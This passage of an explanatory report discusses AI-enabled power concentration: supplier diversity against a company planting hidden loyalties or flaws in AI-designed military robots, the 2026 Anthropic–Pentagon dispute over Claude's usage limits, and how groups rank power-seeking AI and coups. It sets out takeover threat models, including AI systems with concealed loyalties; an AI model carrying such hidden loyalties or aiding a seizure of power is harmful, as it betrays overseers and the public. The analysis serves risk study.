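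*Several independent suppliers* would keep one company's hidden loyalty or security flaw from affecting the whole army. But if every manufacturer used the same company's AI to design its robots, that company could still compromise all of them. Having more suppliers also means more people might try to take power. With ten equal suppliers, each would provide a tenth of the machines, which Davidson thinks could be enough for a coup if the others did nothing, so the other nine-tenths need standing orders to resist.

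Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. It argues that they would still help because some people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, and because powerful people who don't know who would win have reason to keep one another in check. 80,000 Hours adds that a safeguard against one group can help another seize power. For example, stricter government oversight of AI companies would make a takeover harder for executives and easier for officials.

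### Who sets the limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought over this question in public. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

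In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans.

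The department argued that a private company should not decide how the military fights. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree, and said that otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

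The courts have disagreed. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge, Rita Lin, also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

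On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

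Both sides had a point about who should hold power. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that when governments buy advanced AI, the developer's values can replace those of elected officials, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint. But if the law is the only limit on the government's use of AI, citizens depend on the government's reading of it until a court intervenes. The California court took six months to give its final ruling.

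The dispute also shows that two of Forethought's safeguards can work against each other. Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, but it also lets the state replace a company that refuses its demands. A limit that binds only one supplier may do little more than cause a delay. Congress could solve this by writing the two limits into law for every supplier, and the Democrats who won both houses in November might try. But Trump could veto the bill, and a future government that had already seized power could ignore the law.

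### How published lists rank the problem

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first on its list of the most pressing problems since 2016, but it used to concentrate on AI systems whose own goals conflict with human interests. In June 2025 it widened the list to cover other dangers from AI (80,000 Hours, *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 2025). The version that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January put power-seeking AI first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third, with war between great powers lower down. The main list has no separate entry for ordinary democratic backsliding.

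80,000 Hours ranks problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can make progress on them, so a problem can rank high partly because few people work on it. 80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its exact order is wrong in some ways. It also says that AI problems would stand out less for people who care less about future generations and doubt that AI will soon transform the world. If AI did transform the world by 2030, AI problems would plausibly stay near the top even for people who care only about humans alive today.

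Other organizations differ in how much priority they give the problem. Forethought says that preventing AI-enabled coups should be a top priority for anyone committed to democracy and freedom. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement, which hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed, compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't mention dictatorship. The center's longer *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) does include concentration of power, as one form of malicious use. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals include accountable institutions and representative decision-making, but the 17 goals are not ranked.
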